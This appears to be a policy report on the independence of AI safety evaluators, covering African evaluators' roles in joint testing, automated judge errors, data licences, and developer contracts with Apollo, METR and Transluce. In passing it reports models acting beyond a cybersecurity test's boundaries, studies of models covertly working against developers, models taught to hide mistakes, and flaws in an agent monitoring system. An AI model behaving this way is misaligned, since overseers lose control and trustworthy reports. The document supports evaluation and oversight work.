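| IrokoBench | Reasoning and knowledge, 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| Qhala | Critique of OpenAI's medical benchmark | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwanda-led review | AI in African universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African | Partial | Partial |
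| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets | African | African | High |

Only Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African SAfriSenti project had high independence. Sunbird tested how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation paid for powerful graphics processors, which Sunbird used for only about 20 hours. The SAfriSenti team collected over 115,000 tweets in five languages, and volunteers labelled them. The project had no dedicated funding and used paid cloud services and university computers.

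Both teams therefore controlled a complete evaluation at modest cost. But neither was testing the safety of a frontier developer's model, so no developer could stop them by withdrawing access. A team that wanted to test GPT models for fraud in Kinyarwanda could still depend on OpenAI for access, even if it owned all its computers.

Other teams designed their own tests but relied on company support to run them. AfroBench used credits from Google and OpenAI. IrokoBench, which also tests models in African languages, combined five short-term sources of support, each with its own application. OpenAI gave free credits to Uhura, a project of the Masakhane research community, and several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI. None of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically for the long term. Amazon's research credits, for example, run in twelve-month cycles,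 and researchers must compete for them again each time. A team might use its credits to test this year's models and then be unable to afford to test next year's. The AfroBench team reduced this problem by producing a smaller version that costs less to run.

In the Barcelona study, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans, and researchers in Spain did all the computing. They used one consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of hardware doesn't explain this division of labour. The study credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images and records no African role in design or analysis. Adan and colleagues think the African sites lacked the right combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. Collecting scans would have done little to help the sites develop it.

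In these twelve cases, teams that controlled design were at most partly independent unless they also controlled their infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The result also depends on how they classify funding. They count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own infrastructure, since the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant, but they count company credits as giving partial control at most. Sunbird would look less independent if they classified funding by what happens when the grant ends.

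The sample is small and includes only projects with good public documentation. Two of the twelve ran no models. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, but Adan and colleagues note that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

### Kenya and the other institutes

Adan and colleagues also recorded the role of each of the ten member institutes in the international network's three published joint exercises.

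The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024 that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the pilot's report documents no African role in that analysis. In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, Kenya's institute annotated the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili chapter.

In the agent exercise five months later, Kenya's institute also wrote ten new fraud tasks, with simulated tools for the agents to use. It translated and annotated the Kiswahili material and helped analyse records from the cybersecurity tests. Writing the tools was a real advance, because it takes programming as well as local knowledge. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, using its own scoring framework. There is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise.

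The table gives each institute's main role in each exercise. The institutes that led also ran models. "Other work" means translation, annotation, analysis or task design with no record of running a model.

| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Other work | Did not take part |
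| Japan | Not recorded | Led | Other work |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| France | Not recorded | Other work | Ran tests |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Other work | Ran tests |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Other work | Ran tests |
| Canada | Not recorded | Other work | Other work |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Other work | Other work |

Kenya's role is hard to attribute to national income alone, because Canada is rich and appears to have had the same role. Canada translated, annotated and wrote the chapters on Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of it running models or designing new parts of a test. Either country may have chosen to specialise, and the report may omit some of their work. The role could still affect the two countries differently, because Canadian staff could learn to run models elsewhere in their country's large AI research sector, while a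 Kenyan evaluator probably has fewer alternatives.

### Where automated judges go wrong

In the agent exercise, one automated judge disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues found the highest disagreement rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task.

The judges sometimes made basic mistakes. They classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. They also sometimes passed agents that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, although the annotators counted this as a failure. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than people, so a team that relied on them would usually have overestimated the agents' safety.

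Adan and colleagues note that the judges performed worst in the languages of the participants who had the least control over the judges. No Indian institute took part, although two of the languages tested, Telugu and Hindi, are Indian. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of authority caused the errors, and results from the earlier multilingual exercise are a reason to be cautious about that explanation. Vij and colleagues found the most disagreement in Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan co-led that exercise and ran its own tests. Kiswahili was not among the six languages where disagreement exceeded 5%. The judges and tasks differed between the exercises, and an agent's actions are harder to grade than a single answer.

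Automated judges can also do fairly well in South Asian languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) describes a check in which 18 bilingual annotators graded 3,000 model responses that GPT-4o had also graded. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The average across languages was 0.63. If chance would produce 40% agreement, for example, this average would correspond to about 78% observed agreement. Some of the disagreements were over borderline cases.

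A good average can still hide inconsistent decisions. In one example from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

A local evaluator should therefore check a judge against native speakers before trusting it in a new language. If the judge fails the check, someone has to change its instructions and run it again. Annotators in Nairobi can find the fault, but if they have never operated the judge, they have to ask their partner to fix it.

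### The case for specialisation

Dividing the work also has large benefits. Singapore's institute ran the main tests on one platform with one annotation guide, which made the results easier to compare. No single institute is likely to employ native speakers of ten languages, and ten institutes would each pay for much the same software if they built their own testing platforms.

Specialists also notice things a central team would miss. When Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese test, it found that machine translation kept mixing in Mandarin and needed heavy correction. Some questions meant to test malicious use no longer made sense for the intended users, Hong Kong immigrants living under Canadian law.

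Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a large evaluator can set up and run a test in 10 working days, while a local one needs 40. The local evaluator can grade the answers in 20 days, while the large one needs 50 because it has to find and supervise translators. If the large evaluator runs the test and the local one grades it, the work takes 30 days, compared with 60 for the local evaluator alone.

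The extra 30 days allow the local evaluator to repeat the test without the partner. That is probably too much time for a single study. It is more reasonable if developers update their models several times a year and the large partner plans to test only one version. The local evaluator would also get faster with practice, so its second test might take 40 days instead of 60. Until it can run the test alone, it can't easily check the partner's results, and it can't investigate a local problem that the partner finds uninteresting.

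### The consultancy problem in East African universities

Universities in East Africa have long done research in which outsiders choose the questions. In 2003 and 2004, Wight interviewed 29 professionals in health-related social science, most of them Ugandan. By most estimates, academics spent about half their working time on paid consultancies, usually for aid organisations or government departments. A research associate might earn $250 a month from a university, while a consultancy could pay that much in a day.

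The money was welcome, but the work left little time for teaching or for the researchers' own projects. Clients wanted reports quickly, and few people outside the commissioning organisation read them. Several researchers said they needed permission to publish, though none knew of a client refusing it. Wight thinks lack of time was the more likely obstacle. Experienced researchers could end up with a long list of reports and very few journal articles, which hurt their chances of senior jobs.

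*The Importance of Research in a University* (Mamdani, 2011) describes how consultancy affected the Makerere Institute of Social Research in Uganda, which Mamdani began to direct in June 2010. Its seven researchers, himself included, had no settled specialisms and might work on primary education, then roads, then HIV, depending on what clients wanted. The institute's ten-year plan provided for buying only about 100 books. Mamdani argues that consultants learn to find answers for a client but not to formulate the problem. In his view, Africa ends up supplying data to outside academics, who turn it into theories and send them back.

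An evaluator that spends years grading answers to imported questions could end up in a similar position. An important difference is that many of the academics Wight describes had been trained to do independent research but then had no time for it, whereas a newly recruited annotator may never have had the training.

Not everyone agreed with Mamdani. *Mamdani was wrong on Makerere researchers*, a reply in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision, says that Makerere chooses the areas in which donors support its research and that applicants have to identify important problems themselves. It accepts that consultancy may be common among good researchers in the social sciences and humanities. Two of Wight's interviewees also questioned whether consultancies had to come at the expense of publishing or teaching. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *African Academics Drawn Increasingly to Consultancy* (2015)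 reports that Makerere's leaders attributed the appeal of consultancy partly to low salaries and a lack of research funds. If they were right, banning consultancies would reduce researchers' incomes without providing funds for research.

This evidence consists of interviews and the views of people inside the universities. It shows how a busy researcher can gradually lose the chance to do original work, but it can't show how much research people there would have done without outside clients.

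Mamdani wanted researchers to practise setting questions. His institute started holding two reading groups and two seminars a month. In the seminars, each person presented a proposal and placed it within existing debates. The institute also planned a five-year doctoral programme so that students could train where they would later work. A local evaluator could do something similar on a small scale by giving each annotator a few paid weeks a year to propose and try out a new test.

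Wight suggests that clients should contract with institutions instead of individuals and add about 30% for overheads. University departments often received 5% to 20%, if anything. The director of one large programme told him, "Africa is poor, but it is not cheap!" On a $60,000 evaluation contract, 30% would be $18,000, enough to pay someone on $50,000 a year to work on the organisation's own questions for about four months. Wight's interviewees all liked the idea in principle, but warned that university offices paid slowly, that some clients wanted a particular person, and that researchers would go on taking private contracts to keep the whole fee.

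### Terms that widen the local role

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into conditions that anyone can check against the published record of a joint exercise. The most ambitious condition is that each participant should lead at least one kind of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring. In the agent exercise, Kenya could have led the fraud tasks, and would then have decided whether an agent passes if it drafts a scam message but waits for approval before sending it.

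However, results scored under different rules are hard to compare. The partners could publish a common score for every language and a second under the local rules. That would take more work, but a large gap between the two scores would itself be a useful finding.

Adan and colleagues also want participants to get model access and computing directly, without going through the lead's platform. This need not be expensive for a simple chatbot test. Putting the 699 questions in the multilingual exercise to two models produces 1,398 answers in each language. Testing agents takes more computing and engineering. With a closed model, the local evaluator would need an account in its own name that stays open after the joint exercise ends.

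The terms should state how long access lasts, preferably several years, and how to renew it. Adan and colleagues add that organisers should validate automated judges in each language, and that participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build.

The multilingual exercise met part of this last condition. The organisers put its datasets and metrics on Singapore's open-source testing platform, Moonshot, and both models were open-weight. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the evaluation, but in practice anyone with the staff and computers could run something very close to it. The agent exercise would be harder to reproduce because its report doesn't name the models, one of which was closed.

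None of these conditions guarantees that the local team will learn the missing jobs. Partners could agree a written schedule like this one:

| Stage | Local evaluator | Large partner |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Translates, annotates and writes some tasks; two staff work alongside the people running the models | Runs and scores the test |
| Second test | Runs the models in its own language and leads one group of tasks, including scoring | Runs the other languages and compares results |
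| Third test | Designs, runs and scores a complete test | Checks a sample |
| One year later | Repeats the test on a newer model by itself | Provides access but no staff |

The last stage matters most because it shows whether the local team can manage alone. The partner's obligation to provide access should continue until that stage is complete, because a delay could otherwise leave the local evaluator with half the training. At least two people should learn each job, in case one leaves. The local evaluator should also be able to decline a role. A community of linguists, for example, may not want to maintain testing software and could reasonably share an engineer with another organisation instead.

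### Who keeps the data

A joint evaluation can produce valuable material, such as thousands of graded answers and a set of questions in a language with little digital text. If the large partner owns this material, the local team may need permission to use its own work. If the partners publish it under an ordinary open licence, the local team can use it freely, but so can the largest companies.

*Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on a collection of South African speech, warns that standard licences can unintentionally weaken a community's ownership of such material. One reason, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, an explainer from CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre on technology law, is that these licences give every user the same rights on the same terms, whether a student in Kisumu or a multinational company.

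The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) is an attempt to fix this. Its conditions vary with where users are and how developed their setting is, and it includes duties to share benefits (Okorie and Omino, 2025, *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*). Maseno University in Kenya used the licence in 2025 for datasets in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya (CIPIT, *NOODL*). The licence is still new, and Tarkowski (2026, *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*) treats it as an experiment with limits as well as promise.

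*The Esethu Framework* (2025) puts more emphasis on money. Under its licence, fees from users pay for expanding the dataset and, as *Swivuriso* adds, for local jobs. The paper tries the idea out on a dataset of isiXhosa speech and reports that training on it improved speech recognition by up to 4.6%. This is evidence that the recordings are useful, but it doesn't show that enough companies will pay for them to keep the scheme going.

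These licences suit recordings and text that a community wants others to use. But a developer that trains a model on safety test questions can raise the model's score without making it much safer, so local evaluators should keep some questions private, whatever licence covers the rest. Evaluators would also struggle to prove that a company had trained on their data in breach of a licence, since developers rarely disclose exactly what they train on.

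The simplest contract would let the local evaluator, or the community it works with, own the questions, translations and grades the evaluator produced. The partner would get a licence to use this material for the agreed evaluation and to check the results, but would need separate permission to train a model on the material. The local evaluator would also need a permanent right to use the partner's scoring code and testing tools, because it might be unable to run the test without them.

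## Access, publication and exclusivity in evaluation contracts

A developer can pay a local evaluator well and let it keep its data, yet still leave it little freedom by restricting what it may examine, what it may publish and whom else it may work for. The most detailed evidence on such terms comes from agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. None of those evaluators was local, so any lesson for an organisation in Nairobi or Bogotá is an inference.

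### What a contract can restrict

A contract's scope is the set of questions the evaluator may investigate. A developer might agree to tests for fraud in Kiswahili but not for political manipulation. If the model then gave a worrying answer about an election, the evaluator would have no right to use its access to investigate further.

Depth of access matters too. Most evaluators get only black-box access, but a contract can also provide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, checkpoints (versions saved during training), internal records and conversations with staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for deeper access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But a company may use a model internally long before then, and the danger of that use depends partly on how well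 the company monitors it. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problems behind the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work. A local evaluator testing how a released chatbot answers people in Wolof needs such access much less.

An evaluator can have deep access to a model but little time to use it. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before releasing a model was more than three weeks, and another reported more than two. An evaluator that first had to translate its questions and find native speakers to grade the answers could spend most of two weeks preparing.

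Confidentiality clauses can cover more than technical secrets. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Evaluators also have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to withhold. A local evaluator has this problem whenever it enters an unpublished test question into a developer's model.

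The same Future of Life Institute survey lists several ways to publish the findings. The least restrictive lets the evaluator publish without approval once the model is released. In another, the evaluator publishes after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the report. A company can also promise in advance to reprint an independent report in full, or review the report and publish it itself. Redaction usually removes only parts of a report, but a company with a right of approval can block all of it.

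These limits apply even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text.

### Why exclusivity hurts small evaluators most

An exclusivity clause stops an evaluator from working for the client's rivals. Suppose each client has a 30% chance of ending its contract in a given year, independently of the others. An evaluator with two clients then has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of losing both in the same year, while an evaluator limited to one client by an exclusivity clause has a 30% chance of losing all its contract work. Real clients are less independent, since a fall in AI investment could make both leave at once, but a second client still reduces the risk.

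The evaluator also learns less. Its staff become experts in one company's models and tools, but they may be unable to use that expertise elsewhere, and they can't compare the company's models with its rivals'. If one developer's model complies with a request for help with fraud in Hausa and another's refuses, a team that tested both could show that a safer answer was possible.

A large firm can avoid most of these problems by assigning different people to different clients. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on its Claude models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. At an evaluator with four staff, the same two engineers probably run every test, so a clause that binds only those two effectively binds the whole organisation.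 A six-month ban after the contract ends could leave it with no work from any developer during that time.

The developer could pay the evaluator for exclusivity. If the restriction costs the evaluator a $95,000 contract with a rival developer, the developer could add $95,000 to its fee. The evaluator would have the same income, but more of it would come from one client.

### The September pledges

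In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Amodei also said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

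Anthropic then chose Accenture as the first of these embedded evaluators, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the project, Tom's Guide reported. Anthropic said it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Accenture and Anthropic had already formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help other companies use Claude, and Accenture could lose some of that business if an evaluation frightened customers away. Accenture's partnership with OpenAI makes it less reliant on Anthropic but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. Many local evaluators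 would easily meet that condition.

### The October dispute over publication

Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in its talks with some evaluators. The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. They were considering having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

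Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The most damaging claims come from unnamed people, but Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

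OpenAI had recently kept tighter control than its reply suggests. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They still found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards.

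The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a developer can influence a report without using a contractual right. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Reuters reported that they stood by their findings and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that when they wrote, edited and redacted the report, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A local evaluator hoping for a second contract would probably feel more pressure than METR, which takes no money from AI companies.

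In October, OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the remaining employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to.

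### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "deep access", including checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

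| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second study not yet fully agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
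| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR had wanted a wider scope. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents, whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. The newsletter thezvi points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed. But METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within the chosen training run.

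Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than public oversight, although it also plans to publish what it learns. The newsletter cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. It is awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a possible buyer, even after declining to sell.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw reasoning, past test transcripts and some of OpenAI's safety documents, and can run some of their own tests. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce accepts no payment, though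 OpenAI supplies the computing, devices and office space.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version and can hear complaints about access or redactions. Transluce describes this committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's structure.

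The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most troubling of these terms. ITPro reported that OpenAI had already decided not to release a new Astra model because of safety concerns. The public may have a particular interest in what evaluators found in a model too unsafe to release, but this clause could keep those results private permanently.

Transluce also hopes to do a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The details are still open, so it may have to finish its first report while negotiating access for the broader assessment, which gives it a reason to word that report tactfully.

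### Apollo's terms, clause by clause

Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By the January estimate of 15 to 20 employees, those six would be 30% to 40% of Apollo. If the agreement also barred them from working for other developers, Apollo would have few people left to do so.

The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims.

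UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, since Apollo can't easily judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a document Apollo hasn't seen.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators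 find their blind spots. An employee who knows of a problem is unlikely to raise it if Apollo has to tell OpenAI first.

The publication terms, which thezvi quotes, let OpenAI request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check those conclusions.

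Another clause covers what employees tell the evaluator. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or if Apollo establishes it independently, for example from a log. If the log falls outside the agreed period, Apollo may be unable to verify the claim. If OpenAI also declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers may not learn what information is missing.

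This clause has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be mistaken, but it also lets the company under assessment block information that may be true. Apollo calls its right to describe such obstacles "meta-transparency". The right keeps readers from mistaking a limited evaluation for a complete one, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence.

Balesni, Korbak and the third dismissed employee saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

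The dispute continued in December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes gives little detail, and Apollo has not yet published its reports. But Apollo criticised OpenAI while the project was still under way, which suggests that its right to discuss the limits on its access has some value.

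### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

AEF-1 sets a usual minimum of 20 business days. The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system lasted only 16 weekdays. Transluce's six weeks contain 30 weekdays, less holidays, and Apollo's four months contain more than 80, so on length alone both November agreements exceed the minimum.

Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under, which should make its pilot easier to compare with later ones. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can fail to meet it and still call the work an independent evaluation.

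The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 deals more directly with embedded work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access, protection from retaliation, and the separation from other business that Accenture lacks. The Apollo and Transluce agreements partly meet the first demand, because each evaluator draws its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove the evidence for them. The agreements fall well short on access. Transluce can appeal if it disagrees with OpenAI, but this offers little protection against the simplest form of retaliation, which is not inviting an evaluator back.

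### Clauses that protect secrets at less cost

Developers have reason to be cautious, because a researcher who has seen how one company trains its models could, even unintentionally, save a rival months of work. Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external partners had identified incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Such incidents are a good argument for strict rules on how evaluators run dangerous tests, but not for controlling what they publish afterwards.

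Most of these concerns can be addressed with terms that restrict the evaluator less than those developers have sought. The right-hand column below lists suggested terms, some of which the existing agreements already include in part.

| The developer's concern | Clause that costs more independence | Clause that costs less |
|---|---|---|
| Staff take secrets to a rival | A ban on working for rivals | Devices that stay on site, and a short ban on named people doing the same work for a rival |
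| A report reveals a trade secret | Approval of the whole report | Redaction on listed grounds, within a deadline, with every cut marked |
| A report reveals an unreleased product | A permanent ban on results about internal models | A delay until release or a fixed date, whichever comes first |
| An employee gives wrong information | Publication only with the company's attestation or independent proof | A chance for the company to correct the statement, with its reply printed in the report |

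The first row matters most to a small evaluator. A device that never leaves the building protects files without making the evaluator give up a client. It doesn't protect what people remember, which is the best argument for a short ban on the few people who saw the most sensitive material. An escort is a reasonable precaution when an evaluator reads source code, but is likely to spoil an interview with an employee who has a complaint.

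A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, a training method that teaches a model to hide its mistakes may be both a trade secret and the most important finding in the report. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Better wording can't fully solve the problem, but the evaluator could give the unredacted report to a government safety institute, which could confirm publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The developer would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets and would lose the final say over whether outsiders could check the evidence.

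A deadline for redaction requests is also important. If the developer has 15 working days to make them and the evaluator may publish once that period ends, the developer can't block publication by never replying.

### Legal protection for evaluators

An evaluator without a contract can publish what it likes, but it may break a developer's terms of use by trying to make a model misbehave. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* presents an open letter asking AI companies for legal and technical protection for good-faith research. A company could provide this by promising not to sue such researchers or close their accounts. The second promise may matter more day to day, since closing an account takes a company almost no effort and ends a test immediately.

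A signed contract also exposes an evaluator to legal claims. If an evaluator with a budget of $500,000 accidentally disclosed something confidential, a $1 million claim would close it, and it could hardly afford to defend itself in a Californian court. A local evaluator should therefore ask for a cap on damages, perhaps equal to the value of the contract, and for arbitration in its own country. It also needs an exception to confidentiality that lets it report serious dangers to its own regulator. Without that exception, a Kenyan organisation that discovered a new kind of mobile-money fraud might have to ask a company in San Francisco for permission to warn Kenyan officials.

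### What a new local evaluator could expect

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluation firms it has not worked with, while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Almost all local evaluators would be new to Anthropic, so they could expect stricter terms than METR, even if their tests involved much less sensitive information.

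A right to comment on a new evaluator's first report would be enough to catch honest mistakes, such as a misread result. If a developer insists on a right to approve reports, the contract should say when that right ends, for example after the first report or after six months. Otherwise the developer could treat the evaluator as new for years.

A local evaluator could also end up in a role where it produces no report of its own. In November 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside testing: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and "probing" by subject experts, who try a model on real tasks and contribute their observations to OpenAI's assessment. Local specialists would fit most easily into probing.

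The small evaluator also has little bargaining power. NPR described a lopsided relationship even between developers and established evaluators. Apollo and Transluce could accept narrow terms and still attract public attention when they explained what was missing. If an evaluator in Kampala did the same, few people might notice, and the developer could choose someone else next time. Local evaluators could improve their position by agreeing on a standard contract and refusing to sign anything weaker, though they should first check that competition law allows it.

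Local evaluators' strongest alternative to a partnership is to test models already on the market, which requires no special contract or approval. They shouldn't give this up in exchange for deeper access. The contract should state that confidentiality covers only information the developer has supplied privately, and that the evaluator may keep testing every public model, including the developer's own, and publish the results without asking permission. If the developer refused to approve a report on an unreleased model, the evaluator could then repeat the tests on the day of release, using its own questions and an ordinary account.

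## Who appoints and pays the evaluator

An evaluator with every right to publish may still write a mild report if the company it evaluates decides whether to hire it again. Suppose the company rehires a lenient evaluator with probability $r_L$ and a strict one with probability $r_S$, and that another contract is worth $V$ in profit. Let $q$ be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and $D$ the amount the evaluator would then lose. Leniency pays if

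$$(r_L - r_S) \times V > q \times D$$

In a hypothetical example, another contract is worth $20,000, and the company rehires 90% of lenient evaluators but only 50% of strict ones. Leniency then gains the evaluator $8,000 on average. It also carries a 2% chance of losing $200,000 in other business, an average loss of $4,000, so the evaluator still earns more by being lenient. It can do this without lying, by choosing a milder word or skipping a follow-up test, and over time evaluators that do so will get more of the work.

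### Refusing the company's money

An evaluator that, like METR, takes no fee avoids one source of pressure. But it still needs an invitation to test an unreleased model, so $V$ becomes the value of the next invitation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer has agreed to them or bought them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

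Among the embedded evaluators of late 2026, Accenture will receive payment directly from Anthropic, while Transluce accepts no fee but relies on OpenAI for access. If Anthropic instead paid the same money into a fund that picked the evaluator, Accenture would have less reason to please Anthropic.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The idea comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients.

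A local evaluator that tests only released models feels this pressure only if it hopes for a contract, free credits or early access. But an organisation with few donors may be unable to refuse a developer's money.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

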